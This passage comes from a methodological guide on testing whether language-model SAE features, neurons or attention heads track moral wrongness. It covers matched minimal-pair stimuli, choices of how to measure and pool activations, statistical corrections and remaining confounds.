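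In the original story, the accidental death differs from the neutral act in two ways: Grace's belief is false, and somebody dies. Young (2011) describes a control that separates these, in which an "extra-lucky" Grace mistakes poison for sugar but the coworker forgets to drink the coffee. As the researchers had predicted, people still blamed her for the false belief. A harm detector should be inactive on this version, while a detector of false beliefs should remain active. A feature for danger might also remain active, since the cup still contains poison.

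The brain results illustrate how a response can depend on belief without matching wrongness. Young and colleagues measured activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a region involved in reasoning about other people's minds. It responded to all four kinds of story, but most strongly to attempted harm, whereas a wrongness detector should respond at least as strongly to intentional harm. In later work that Tsoi and Young describe, the region's average activity was the same for intentional and accidental harm, but the spatial pattern differed. Similarly, a single SAE feature could have equal activations on two texts that a probe over many features can distinguish.

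### Writing the four versions

*Neuroanatomical correlates of forgiving unintentional harms* used 144 such stories, made from 36 scenarios in four versions each. Each story has four parts: the background, a hint of the outcome, the agent's belief and the consequence. Participants read only one version of each scenario. But a language model keeps no memory between separate prompts, so the experimenter can run all four versions of each scenario and compare them.

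Reading the activation after each part shows which part first produces a difference.

Stories about poisoning end differently depending on whether the victim survives. A template about Nora can avoid this:

- "The envelope held [the charity's cash / Nora's wages]. Nora believed that it held [the charity's cash / her wages]. She took it home and spent the money."

The last sentence is the same in all four versions, so the experimenter can compare its tokens directly. The attempted theft and the accidental one contain nearly the same words, but "the charity's cash" appears in a different position in each. A detector of that phrase might still respond more to the later mention, so half of the scenarios should give the belief first. The background should also explain the mistake, for instance with a wrong label on the envelope. Otherwise Nora may seem careless, and the accidental version would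 involve some wrongdoing.

No published study appears to have run belief-by-outcome texts through a language model and measured its SAE features or other internal components. Existing studies test only the models' answers. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected stories from 24 cognitive science papers and annotated each with the factors it varied, such as whether someone violated a norm or could have avoided the harm. These stories could serve as test items. The models weighed the factors quite differently from people, so a model's judgments may not match human ratings. The experimenter should therefore ask the model to judge each version in a separate run and check whether the feature follows those judgments.

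*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) offers another way to separate intention from outcome. Its scenarios vary whether the harm is a means to the agent's goal or a side effect, and whether it is avoidable. People judged harm to be less permissible and more intentional when it was avoidable and used as a means, and the judgments of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 correlated positively with theirs. The researchers used only mild harms because severe ones can overshadow the other factors. Mild harms also suit feature tests, since a death might activate a feature so strongly that the effect of belief is hard to see.

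### The same risk to oneself or to someone else

Changing who suffers is another way to separate harm from wrongness. Liga and colleagues wrote 35 sets of twin pairs. Thirty sets contain a moral pair and a prudential pair that share the scenario and the edit and differ only in who bears the consequence. For example, "Driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt" has a twin about the driver's own seatbelt. The other five sets use an evidence pair instead of a prudential one.

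Three language models checked the pairs by answering the same questions as the human annotators of the main set, and accepted both members of 23 twins. The models usually agreed with people on pairs that both had rated, but they would have kept 14 of the 15 pairs that the annotators' ratings excluded. People might therefore reject a few of the 23 twins.

The twins helped explain an earlier result about neurons. Liga and colleagues had selected 25 neurons per layer that responded differently to moral and other-norm pairs. Replacing their activity with its average on pairs not used for the selection reduced the gap on moral pairs by 5% to 9% in four Llama models when the prompt did not contain "morally". The gap on other-norm pairs barely changed. The neurons therefore seemed specific to morality, but the moral pairs also differed from the other-norm pairs in subject.

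The neurons' apparent selectivity for moral content mostly disappeared on the twins. In Llama 3.2 1B, replacing their activity reduced the gap by 5.9% for the moral twin and 5.4% for the prudential one. In the 3B model, the reductions were 4.5% and 3.8%. Only the two 8B Llama models showed a reliably larger reduction for the moral twin, and the difference was one or two percentage points. The neurons seem to respond mainly to the situation, such as driving without a seatbelt, regardless of who is at risk.

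Other measures did distinguish the twins:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Gap in the model's answers | Larger for the moral member in 11 of 28 combinations of model and frame, smaller in none |
| Probability of moral words after "is a matter of" | Higher for the moral member in 84% of twins |
| Classifier on hidden states | Higher moral score for the moral member in 90% of twins |

The 84% figure covers all 35 twins, and the classifier's 90% appears to as well. On the 23 accepted twins, moral words were more probable for the moral member in 80% of cases. Liga and colleagues trained the classifier on the main pairs and did not retrain it for the twins. It performed above chance in all 14 models, so the hidden states contain information that distinguishes the members, even though the selected neurons respond almost equally to both.

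The researchers conclude that this information follows the moral standard and not just the topic. But the twins change the moral standard by changing the person at risk, so the classifier might be responding to the mention of another person. If moral pairs in the main set mention children and strangers more often, the classifier could have learned to do so during training.

Twins that mention the child in both members would test this explanation:

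- Moral: "Driving your child home with only your own seatbelt fastened"
- Prudential: "Driving your child home with only your child's seatbelt fastened"

The child is at risk in the moral member of the pair, but the phrase "your child's seatbelt" appears only in the prudential member. A detector of that phrase and a detector of moral wrongness should therefore respond in opposite ways.

Twins also can't guarantee equal harm. A child is more vulnerable than an adult and can't consent to the risk. A feature for suffering may depend on the victim too. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that an internal direction for pain gave more weight to first-person pain than to third-person pain at nearly every layer, and that the pronoun alone did not explain the difference. An experimenter who changes the victim of a harm should also change the victim in accidents where nobody is to blame,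 such as a branch falling on Nora or on her child.

### Good and bad luck without conduct

Liga and colleagues wrote a set of pairs about people's luck, including the one about winning or losing a village raffle, to test whether the ten "moral" attention heads favor judgments of conduct. The heads had carried about a fifth more of the effect for other-norm pairs than for descriptive pairs, but the descriptive pairs were all noun phrases about things, while the other-norm pairs described a person doing something.

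The set began with 66 pairs, including one that contrasts getting through the winter with and without a cold. The same three language models checked these pairs and kept 58. The table compares the heads' shares of the effect.

| Comparison of shares | Without "morally" | With "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Other-norm pairs ÷ pairs about things | 1.21 | 1.19 |
| Other-norm pairs ÷ pairs about luck | 1.00 | 1.11 |
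| Pairs about luck ÷ pairs about things | 1.22 | 1.08 |

Without the cue word, the heads responded about equally to judged conduct and luck (ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.09). With the cue word, about half of the original difference remained. Filtering the pairs had little effect on the ratios, which were 1.02 and 1.13 with all 66 pairs instead of 1.00 and 1.11.

The luck pairs separate good and bad events from good and bad conduct, but they don't separate the presence of a person from the grammar of the phrase. Like the other-norm pairs, they use the four sentence templates of the main set, while the pairs about things use a single template of their own. The heads might therefore respond to the form of the phrase rather than to the person in it. Noun phrases about people, such as "The patient's recovery after the operation" and "The patient's relapse after the operation",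 would help separate these explanations.

Luck pairs, such as winning and losing a charity's raffle, are also a useful control for a feature labeled "misuse of charity funds". Both outcomes stay on the topic of charity, and losing is bad for the player, but neither involves misconduct. If the feature responds as strongly to a lost raffle as to a theft, it probably isn't specific to wrongdoing.

### Changing a single number

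A text can also become alarming without any change in its emotional vocabulary. In the emotion study that also varied who was speaking, Sofroniew and colleagues changed the dose in a message about Tylenol, a common painkiller. In both versions, the user feels great after taking the drug and asks for help getting more. Changing one digit raises the dose from 1000 mg, which is safe, to 8000 mg, which is life-threatening.

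At that digit, the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear systematic difference in emotion vectors. In later layers, the vector for "terrified" was higher for the dangerous dose. The difference was largest at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply.

Neither "1" nor "8" is an emotional word, so a detector of emotional vocabulary can't explain the result. The difference also appeared within the user's message, where the user expresses relief, so Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation rather than the emotion the user expresses. At the colon, this assessment is mixed with preparation for the reply. The message describes a danger that has not yet caused harm, and it doesn't mention wrongdoing.

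The same method applies to wrongdoing. In the template "The charity owed Nora [200 / 800] pounds. She paid herself [200 / 800] pounds from its account", changing one digit can change whether Nora takes more than she is owed.

| Owed | Paid | Detector of "800" in the payment | Detector of unequal amounts | Wrongness detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| 200 | 800 | active | active | active |
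| 800 | 800 | active | inactive | inactive |
| 800 | 200 | inactive | active | inactive |

The first two rows alone would leave all three readings open. The four rows together distinguish them, but wrongness still varies with harm, because the charity loses money only when Nora overpays herself. If she instead misread the amount she is owed, the charity would still lose money, but she would not have intended it. The experimenter should record the activation at the end of the second sentence in every layer, because the model has to combine two numbers before it can represent the overpayment.

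### Moral Stories as a source of items

Writing many scenarios by hand takes time, but an existing dataset divides stories into the right parts. For *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers write 12,000 short stories. Each has seven sentences: a norm, a situation, the actor's intention, a moral action and its consequence, and an immoral action and its consequence.

In one story, James wants to tire out his border collie. He either walks her on a leash, and she flops on the floor at home, or he lets her run free, and she jumps on a pedestrian. His goal is the same in both versions while his conduct changes, so the versions are unsuitable for testing a feature that tracks the actor's goal.

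The consequences are the main problem. A classifier given only the action correctly labeled it as moral or immoral in 79% to 84% of cases, depending on how the researchers split the data. Adding the consequence raised its accuracy to 98–99%. Emelin and colleagues explain that writers tended to give moral actions happy endings and immoral actions bad ones, so the classifier could rely on the tone of the ending. For the same reason, an SAE feature for good and bad outcomes could look like an ethics feature on these stories.

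The experimenter can reduce the problem by reading the activation at the end of the action, before the consequence appears. To test the effect of the outcome as well, the experimenter needs to give each action both a harmful and a harmless ending. For example, James's dog could jump on a pedestrian despite being leashed, or run free and come home without bothering anyone. A wrongness detector should then activate when the leash is missing, while a harm detector should activate when the dog jumps on the pedestrian.

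Swapping the endings will often produce odd stories. Given an action, a classifier distinguished its original consequence from the one written for the opposite action in 87% to 90% of cases, and in 92% to 95% when the input also included the context. Some of this accuracy may come from matching pleasant endings to pleasant actions, but many swapped endings probably don't fit. Rewriting the endings and having people check the results is safer.

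The actions also need editing. Emelin and colleagues told the writers to avoid morally charged words, but the classifier's success on actions alone suggests that some verbal clues remain. In most stories, the two actions differ in much of their wording, so they are not minimal pairs.

Even with both endings, breaking the norm usually creates the greater risk. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) reverses this relation in scenarios written to study how models choose. Following a written approval procedure lets an absent third party suffer a loss, while openly bypassing it prevents the loss and brings the agent no gain. Two language models had to agree on which action was more harmful and which followed the rule, and 264 of 270 scenarios passed. A rule-breaking feature should be active when the agent bypasses the procedure, and a harm feature should be more active when the agent follows it. The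 prediction for a wrongness feature is less clear, because people may disagree about whether bypassing the procedure is wrong.

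## Measuring the difference between two versions of a text

A feature has an activation at every token, so two versions of a text produce two lists of numbers, possibly of different lengths. The experimenter has to reduce these lists to one number per pair of texts. A poor way of doing this can create a difference that has nothing to do with morality, or hide one that does. Trying many options and keeping the best result also creates spurious differences, since 16 layers, four positions and three ways to summarize give 192 results to pick from. The experimenter should choose the layer, position and summary method on a few trial pairs and then keep them fixed.

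### Where to read the activation

| Position | What a difference there may reflect |
|---|---|
| The edited word | The word itself, or its meaning in context |
| Later words that are the same in both versions | The context set by the edit |
| The last token of the text | Anything earlier in the text, and preparation for the next word |
| The last token before a reply | Mostly the coming reply |

In the emotion study, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message from someone whose marriage has been either really "hard" or really "good" lately, followed by an identical description of an anniversary party. At the edited word, the two versions differed most on the "happy" vector in the early layers. In the description of the party, they differed on it in the late layers but hardly at all in the early ones. Reading an early layer at the edited word therefore mostly compares two words, so reading a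 late layer at the shared words is a better test of whether the context matters.

The response to negation also depends on the layer. Early layers responded similarly to an emotion word whether a user reported feeling the emotion or not feeling it. By the late layers, the response to the negated version had dropped to nearly zero. An early-layer feature may therefore respond to "nothing disgraceful" as if it were "disgraceful", even if the model resolves the negation in a later layer. Each dictionary covers one layer, so following this change requires several.

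Many studies measure features only at the last token. *Follow the Features* (2026), a paper on choosing training examples by their SAE features, gives the usual reason: only the last token can draw on every other token in the text. But measuring only there misses features that are active only in the middle of a text.

### Maximum, mean or aligned position

An experimenter who reads many tokens can compare two versions of a text by their maximum activation, their mean activation, or the difference at each matching position. Studies of hidden states and probes disagree about which summary works best. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the last token separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than the maximum in all three models they tested. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), the maximum detected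 made-up answers better than the mean in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for environmental content and the maximum for social and governance content.

The main concern for minimal pairs is length. In an invented example, feature A is active on a random 5% of tokens, whatever the text is about, and feature B has an activation of 8 on one word and 0 on all others.

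| Length of text | Feature A: chance that the maximum is above 0 | Feature B: mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 40% | 0.8 |
| 20 tokens | 64% | 0.4 |

The chance that Feature A fires at least once in a text of $n$ tokens is $1-0.95^n$. If the wrongful versions are twice as long as the innocent ones, taking the maximum over tokens makes Feature A seem to detect wrongness. Taking the mean makes Feature B seem to respond half as strongly to the wrongful version, although its response to the word is the same. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) recommends comparing such methods only at a fixed text length and finds that the choice of method matters most for short texts. Most minimal pairs are short.

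Comparing matching positions avoids both problems. If the versions differ in length, the experimenter can still align the words after the edit by counting back from the end.

Averages and maxima should also leave out the special token that marks the start of a text. In the models that Liga and colleagues checked, its hidden state had a length of 425 to 499, compared with 5 to 9 for other tokens. Including it distorted their initial scores for how well each dictionary explained the variance of hidden states, where 1 is perfect. Leaving it out raised the score of the dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B from −1625.5 to 0.715 and lowered the score of a dictionary for Llama 3.2 1B from 0.9992 to 0.831.

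Liga and colleagues mostly used the absolute change in a feature's activation between the two versions, which measures how much the feature responds to the edit but not in which direction. If a feature rises by 3 on half of the wrongful versions and falls by 3 on the other half, its mean absolute change is 3 but its mean signed change is 0. A feature that detects wrongness should rise consistently on the wrongful versions, so testing for one requires the signed change.

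### How much of the difference the dictionary captures

A dictionary can rebuild both hidden states well and still miss what changed between them, because the change is usually small. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the difference between the hidden states of the two versions at the chosen token, and $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ the difference between the dictionary's two reconstructions. Liga and colleagues define capture as

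$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\|\mathbf{d}-\hat{\mathbf{d}}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2}$$

A value of 1 means the dictionary reproduces the whole difference. The table below shows three invented dictionaries applied to the same pair of two-dimensional hidden states.

| | Better version | Worse version | Difference | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (10, 1) | (10, 3) | (0, 2) | |
| Dictionary A | (9.5, 1.2) | (9.7, 2.8) | (0.2, 1.6) | 0.95 |
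| Dictionary B | (10, 2) | (10, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Dictionary C | (9, 2) | (11, 2) | (2, 0) | −1 |

For Dictionary A, the error in the difference is $(-0.2, 0.4)$, with a squared length of 0.2, so capture is $1 - 0.2/4 = 0.95$. For Dictionary C, the error is $(-2, 2)$, with a squared length of 8, so capture is $1 - 8/4 = -1$. All three dictionaries reconstruct each hidden state with a squared error of at most about 2% of the state's squared length. But Dictionary B returns the same vector for both versions, and Dictionary C puts the change in the wrong coordinate.

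Capture can be negative even when the direction is partly right. If $c$ is the cosine between the two differences and $r$ is the length of $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ divided by that of $\mathbf{d}$, then

$$R^2 = 2rc - r^2$$

With a cosine of 0.4 and equal lengths, capture is $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$. The highest possible capture at a cosine of $c$ is $c^2$, which is 0.16 here.

Liga and colleagues treated a mean capture below 0.5 as a warning, and all 14 of their dictionaries fell below that threshold, with and without "morally" in the prompt. With the word, capture ranged from −1.54 to −0.02 in 13 dictionaries and was 0.38 in the other. Without it, capture ranged from 0.10 to 0.49. In the dictionaries that the researchers examined closely, the reconstruction error was larger than the difference between versions. The error made up 16% to 29% of the squared length of the hidden state, and the difference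 made up 4% to 11%.

If a feature's activation does not change between versions, this therefore shows little about the model, which may represent the difference in the part of its hidden state that the dictionary misses. A change in activation is more informative because it can only come from a change in the hidden state. The feature may still describe that change incorrectly, as with Dictionary C.

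A probe trained on the hidden states can show whether the information is missing from the model or only from the dictionary. Liga and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five standards, such as morality or etiquette, a pair involved. Without the cue word, its median accuracy across the models was 91%, compared with 20% by chance. The part of the hidden state that the dictionary fails to reconstruct can also affect what the model writes. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split this reconstruction error into a part that is a linear function of the hidden state and a part that is not. Both affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

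A more specialized dictionary might capture more. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), dictionaries trained on clinical text had a smaller reconstruction error on clinical text than general-purpose dictionaries did, and less of that error was linear structure that a dictionary could have learned. It is unknown whether training on texts about conduct would help as much with moral differences.

### Three errors that make a component look moral

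The first search by Liga and colleagues illustrates three errors that can affect any comparison of moral texts with other texts. The search was for attention heads, but the remedies also work for SAE features.

One error is to compare raw effects when nearly everything responds more strongly to one group of texts. In each of the seven base models, 86% to 100% of the heads had a larger average effect on the moral pairs than on the descriptive controls. A difference this general, which the researchers call an offset, can't identify particular heads as moral. They removed it by dividing each head's effect on a pair by the total for all heads. If $e_{ih}$ is the effect of head $h$ on pair $i$, its share is

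$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}$$

Suppose three heads have effects of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 on a moral pair and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 on a control pair. Each head's raw effect is twice as large on the moral pair, but the heads' shares of the total effect are 50%, 25% and 25% on both pairs. In Llama 3.2 1B, the most "moral" head's raw effect was 4.6 times as large on moral pairs as on control pairs, but its share was only 2.4 times as large.

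Dividing by the gap in the model's answers instead would not have worked. The next table gives averages for the same model.

| Pairs | Total effect of all heads | Difference in answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Other-norm | 3.4 | 0.25 |
| Descriptive controls | 1.6 | 0.25 |

The difference in answer score is the same for the other-norm pairs and the controls, but the heads' total effect is about twice as large on the other-norm pairs.

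An SAE feature's share is its change divided by the total change of all features in the dictionary. Shares add up to 1, so a feature's share can rise only because other features change less. It therefore helps to report the raw change as well.

A second error is to use control pairs in a different frame from the moral pairs. As described earlier, the offset almost disappeared when the control pairs also ended in "is morally", and features that had seemed specific to morality turned out to track the word "morally". Another check considered only features active on at least a tenth of both the moral and the neutral prompts. At most seven of these strongly separated the moral pairs from the neutral pairs, and at most six strongly separated them from the other-norm pairs. The large surplus of features that distinguished moral from neutral pairs had come from features that were hardly ever active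 in the neutral frame.

The third error is to test components on the pairs used to select them, which neuroscientists call double dipping. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features and none of them responds to morality. If chance alone gives each feature a score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest score will be about 4. That feature's expected score on new pairs is 0. In one analysis by Liga and colleagues, moral specificity ratios of 17.9 and 19.6 fell to 1.9 and 1.5 once the researchers accounted for selection. The remedy is to select on one set of pairs and test on another.

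### Mirror-image selection

Fresh pairs do not remove every effect of selection. Any two groups of texts affect a model's components differently, so components chosen for their strong response to one group will tend to respond more strongly to new texts from that group too. In a pilot on Llama 3.2 1B, 210 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger share on moral pairs than on other-norm pairs. The ten heads with the largest shares on moral pairs and the ten with the largest shares on other-norm pairs had only two heads in common.

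To measure how much of the heads' preference comes from selection alone, Liga and colleagues repeated the selection in reverse. They chose ten heads using half of the moral pairs and tested them on the other half, then did the same with the other-norm pairs. A ratio above 1 in this table means the heads favored the kind of pair used to choose them. The values are averages over 200 random splits and 14 models.

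| Prompt | Heads chosen on moral pairs | Heads chosen on other-norm pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two example sentences, then "… is morally" | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Two example sentences, then "… is" | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| "… is morally" alone | 1.18 | 0.93 |

Morality has no consistent advantage. The 1.18 in the last row does not establish a set of moral heads, because the middle row shows a similar preference for the other norms. When heads were selected directly for the excess of their moral share over their other-norm share, their ratios on fresh pairs were 1.1 to 1.7, depending on the model and prompt. Selecting for the opposite preference gave ratios of 1.0 to 1.6, and selecting heads to separate two kinds of non-moral norm from the other two gave 0.9 to 1.7. Since a split unrelated to morality also reached 1.7, a ratio that high on fresh pairs is no evidence of moral specificity here.

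A control for an ethics feature is a feature selected in the same way on bad manners or imprudence. If the control's bias toward its own category on new pairs is as strong as the ethics feature's bias toward moral pairs, the selection method can explain both biases.

### Testing thousands of features

The unit of analysis should be the pair, not the token or the individual run. For example, measuring 80 pairs against 20 random sets of features each gives 1,600 values. If the 20 values for a pair are nearly the same, the data contain little more information than 80 values, and treating all 1,600 as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow by a factor of up to $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$. Liga and colleagues found this mistake in their own first ablation analysis. In the later one, they computed the intervals for the heads by resampling whole pairs 10,000 times, using the same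 resampled pairs for all 14 models. These intervals show how much the results depend on the choice of pairs, but not how much they would vary in other models.

With 16,384 features and a p-value threshold of 0.05, about 819 features would appear significant by chance even if none responded to the difference. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected proportion of false positives among the features called significant. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05k/m$. The first $k$ features count as significant.

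This correction can make a permutation test useless if there are too few permutations. A permutation test shuffles the labels "moral" and "other-norm" among the pairs and records how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, or about 0.00005 for 20,000 shuffles. But for one feature among 16,384 to be significant on its own, its p-value must be at most $0.05/16{,}384 \approx 0.000003$. With 20,000 shuffles, at least 17 features would have to reach the minimum p-value for any of them to count as significant. Liga and colleagues therefore used at least 20 shuffles per tested feature when they searched the new pairs. They also skipped features active on fewer than five prompts, which reduced the number of tests.

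Running the analysis on artificial data first can reveal such problems. Liga and colleagues planted zero, one, three or eight responsive features in artificial data, and their test found exactly that many in each case.

### When a result supports "no difference"

A study with few pairs will rarely find a significant difference, so a non-significant test does not show that two responses are equal. To claim there is no meaningful difference, the experimenter has to decide beforehand how small a difference would be negligible. Liga and colleagues applied the first matching row of this table to the 97.5% confidence interval for their main ratio, the heads' share on moral pairs divided by the heads' share on other-norm pairs.

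| Confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely above 1.5 | Strong preference for moral pairs |
| Entirely between 0.8 and 1.25 | No meaningful preference |
| Entirely above 1 | Weak to moderate preference for moral pairs |
| Entirely below 1 | Smaller share on moral pairs |
| Anything else | Inconclusive |

The band from 0.8 to 1.25 is symmetric for ratios, because $1/1.25 = 0.8$. US drug regulators use the same band when they assess whether two medicines are equivalent. The band is a convention, and a different question may require a narrower one.

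The result for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B shows why the band is useful. With "morally" in the prompt, the model's ratio was 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 1.27. The interval includes 1, so the difference is not significant by a conventional test, but the data are also compatible with a share two-fifths smaller on moral pairs. By the rule in the table, this result is inconclusive. Of the 14 models, only eight had intervals entirely inside the band with the cue word, and only five without it. The pooled intervals were entirely inside the band in both cases.

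Ratios work poorly for a single SAE feature because its activation is often zero. A band for the difference is more practical. For example, the experimenter could decide in advance to ignore differences smaller than a tenth of the feature's average activation on the theft texts.

### A yardstick for counts

A count of the features that distinguish moral from other texts needs a baseline, such as the earlier comparison that splits the four non-moral norms two against two. The groups must be the same size, because larger groups make smaller differences detectable. Liga and colleagues found more than a handful of features in ten dictionaries. In those ten, the moral comparison with the cue word yielded 29 to 165 features when they used all the pairs, and 7 to 60 when they used 46 pairs in each group.

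For individual neurons, the researchers added yardsticks within morality. They compared 32 pairs with 32 others and counted the neurons that differed, over all layers of a model:

| Comparison | Neurons that differ |
|---|---|
| Two random halves of the moral pairs | At most 2 in 25 of 28 combinations of model and prompt |
| Moral pairs about care against other moral pairs | 13 to 1,900 |
| Moral pairs against other-norm pairs | 180 to 47,000 |

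The two groups in the last row differ in both topic and standard, as do two groups of non-moral norms, so the row is weaker evidence for moral neurons than it appears. If the count were sensitive to the standard, it should be consistently higher for splits between norms than for the comparison within morality, which mainly varies the topic. In 9 of the 28 combinations, at least one of those splits did not exceed the within-morality count. The researchers concluded that such counts cannot distinguish a difference in moral standard from a difference in topic.

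### Checking whether the feature matters to the answer

The experimenter tests whether a feature affects the model's judgment by ablating the feature and measuring the change in the gap between the two versions. The ablation must not remove anything else. Some designs replace the hidden state with the dictionary's reconstruction minus the selected features, which also deletes everything the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

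The toy example from the first section shows the difference. The hidden state was $(1, 3)$, the reconstruction was $(0.8, 2.8)$, and the feature for lying contributed $(0, 2.8)$. Replacing the hidden state with the reduced reconstruction gives $(0.8, 0)$. Subtracting only the feature's contribution gives $(1, 0.2)$, which preserves the reconstruction error. The second method is the ablation from the first section, applied to every selected feature at once. If no features are selected, it leaves the hidden state unchanged, however poorly the dictionary reconstructs it.

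Liga and colleagues adopted this method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) after their first design gave a misleading result. In that design, removing 97 selected features from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B changed the model's moral judgment score by −0.099, compared with −0.092 for 97 random features. Nearly all of the apparent effect came from replacing the hidden state.

Each random set should contain as many features as the selected set, with similar activity. Liga and colleagues used 20 random sets and drew each random feature from the 20 unused features closest in average activation to a selected one. Because very active features may have no close match, Liga and colleagues also reported the length of the vector that each ablation removed. With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$, which occurs when the selected set has a larger effect than every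 random set. Testing many sets of features would therefore require more random sets.

Ablation should also use pairs that were not used for selection, because selecting and testing on the same pairs roughly doubled the effects described earlier. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B without the cue word, for example, the reduction on moral pairs was about 0.10 on the same pairs and 0.054 on held-out ones. The researchers then swapped the two halves and repeated the test so that every pair was used.

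A result can also depend on which dictionary is used. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested SAEs on a model for astronomical images. One dictionary left only 3.2% of the variance unexplained, yet the measured effect of its features varied by more than its own size between dictionaries trained from different random starting points. Researchers who study ethics features should repeat the whole procedure, including the selection, on several dictionaries, because a feature in one may have no exact counterpart in another.

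A feature can detect wrongness even if ablating it has little effect. Sadeghi and Becker tested 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment). In 59 of them, the direction that best detected the concept was different from the one that best changed the model's behavior. They compared directions only at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated neutral sentences by the same amount. Experimenters can apply the same check to ablation by measuring how much the model's predictions on neutral text change when they remove the selected features and when they remove the random ones.

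## Confounds that remain after the stimuli are matched

Careful matching removes only some confounds. A confound is a property that changes with the moral verdict and could by itself explain a feature's response.

| What matching can do | Confound | Example | Best available step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Length | Wrongful versions are longer | Equal token counts |
| Remove it | Template | Only the moral phrases open with a verb | Same templates for all kinds of pair |
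| Remove it | Cue word | Only the moral prompts end in "morally" | Same frame for all kinds of pair |
| Only measure it | Emotional charge | A theft upsets readers more than a deposit does | Rate the charge and add upsetting innocent events |
| Only measure it | Typicality | Writers rarely praise cruelty | Record how probable the model finds each text |
| Only measure it | Fit between cue and content | "Morally" suits a theft better than a harvest | Compare pairs with equal gaps |
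| Not remove it | Constitutive content | A punch that hurts nobody may not be wrong | Keep the harm and vary the consent |
| Not remove it | Whose verdict | The model, the narrator and the public all condemn a theft | Add behavioral and causal tests |
| Not remove it | Ground truth | Raters see a lie where the model may be playing a role | Test what the model itself distinguishes |

Even removable confounds distort results when researchers overlook them. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), one group of probes for malicious prompts classified at least 99% of prompts correctly in four test sets, but only 18% to 37% once the researchers controlled for surface patterns. The probes had learned trigger words and the typical phrasing of instructions.

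Removing one confound doesn't isolate the intended property. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) trains a harm probe on pairs with identical topics, and concludes that the probe "strictly isolates the latent intent to harm" along with the model's safety filtering. Matching the topics rules out topic as what the probe detects, but it doesn't separate intent from safety filtering, or rule out emotional charge or preparation for a refusal.

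A match may also hold only for the texts tested. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares harm probes from four model families with a classifier that uses only the words. On XSTest, where harmless questions also contain alarming words, the probes ranked prompts much better than the classifier, scoring 0.88 to 0.93 against 0.73 (0.5 is chance). On OR-Bench, a set by other authors, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the word classifier scored 0.64, so in one family the probe barely outperformed it. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

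### Emotional charge

Wrongs tend to be more upsetting than innocent acts, but the two can come apart:

| | Calm | Upsetting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful | A clerk backdated a form for a friend. | A nurse slapped a frightened patient. |
| Innocent | A clerk filed a form for a friend. | A nurse comforted a dying patient. |

A feature that detects emotional charge should respond to the emotionally charged items in the right-hand column, and one that detects wrongness should respond to the wrong acts in the top row. The design doesn't fully separate the two, because the slap is also worse than the backdated form. Torture has no calm counterpart, so the experimenter can't make this comparison for extreme wrongs.

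Ratings of emotional charge allow a statistical adjustment:

$$\text{activation} = a + b\cdot\text{wrongful} + c\cdot\text{charge}$$

Here "wrongful" is 1 for wrongful texts and 0 for innocent ones, and $b$ estimates the difference in activation between wrongful and innocent texts of equal charge. If a feature's activation equals the charge, and the charge averages 6 for wrongful texts and 4 for innocent ones, the raw difference is 2 but $b$ is zero. This adjustment is still needed when the difference in charge between the two groups is not statistically significant.

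A similar adjustment works on directions. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* takes a probe's direction $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ and subtracts the part that lies along a nuisance direction $\boldsymbol{\phi}$, which the researchers built from properties such as plausibility and arousal:

$$\boldsymbol{\theta}' = \boldsymbol{\theta} - \frac{\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}}{\|\boldsymbol{\phi}\|^2}\,\boldsymbol{\phi}$$

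Removing the component of $\boldsymbol{\theta}=(3,4)$ along $\boldsymbol{\phi}=(1,0)$ leaves $(0,4)$. The adjusted probes detected grammatical sentences about as well as before. When the researchers instead subtracted the average direction of 26 other grammaticality probes, the probes stopped working, so the method can remove a real signal. For an ethics feature, $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ would be the encoder's weights for that feature, and $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ would be the difference between upsetting and calm innocent texts.

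Either adjustment can remove too much. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), adding negative but morally irrelevant text generally made models more disapproving of other people's behavior, though less consistently in longer scenarios. If charge influences the model's verdict, subtracting it also removes part of what the experimenter wants to measure. Reports should give the result with and without the adjustment.

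### How expected the text is

People condemn cruelty often and praise it rarely, so changing a text's stance also changes how predictable it is. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem for truth, which is confounded with style, topic and frequency in natural text.

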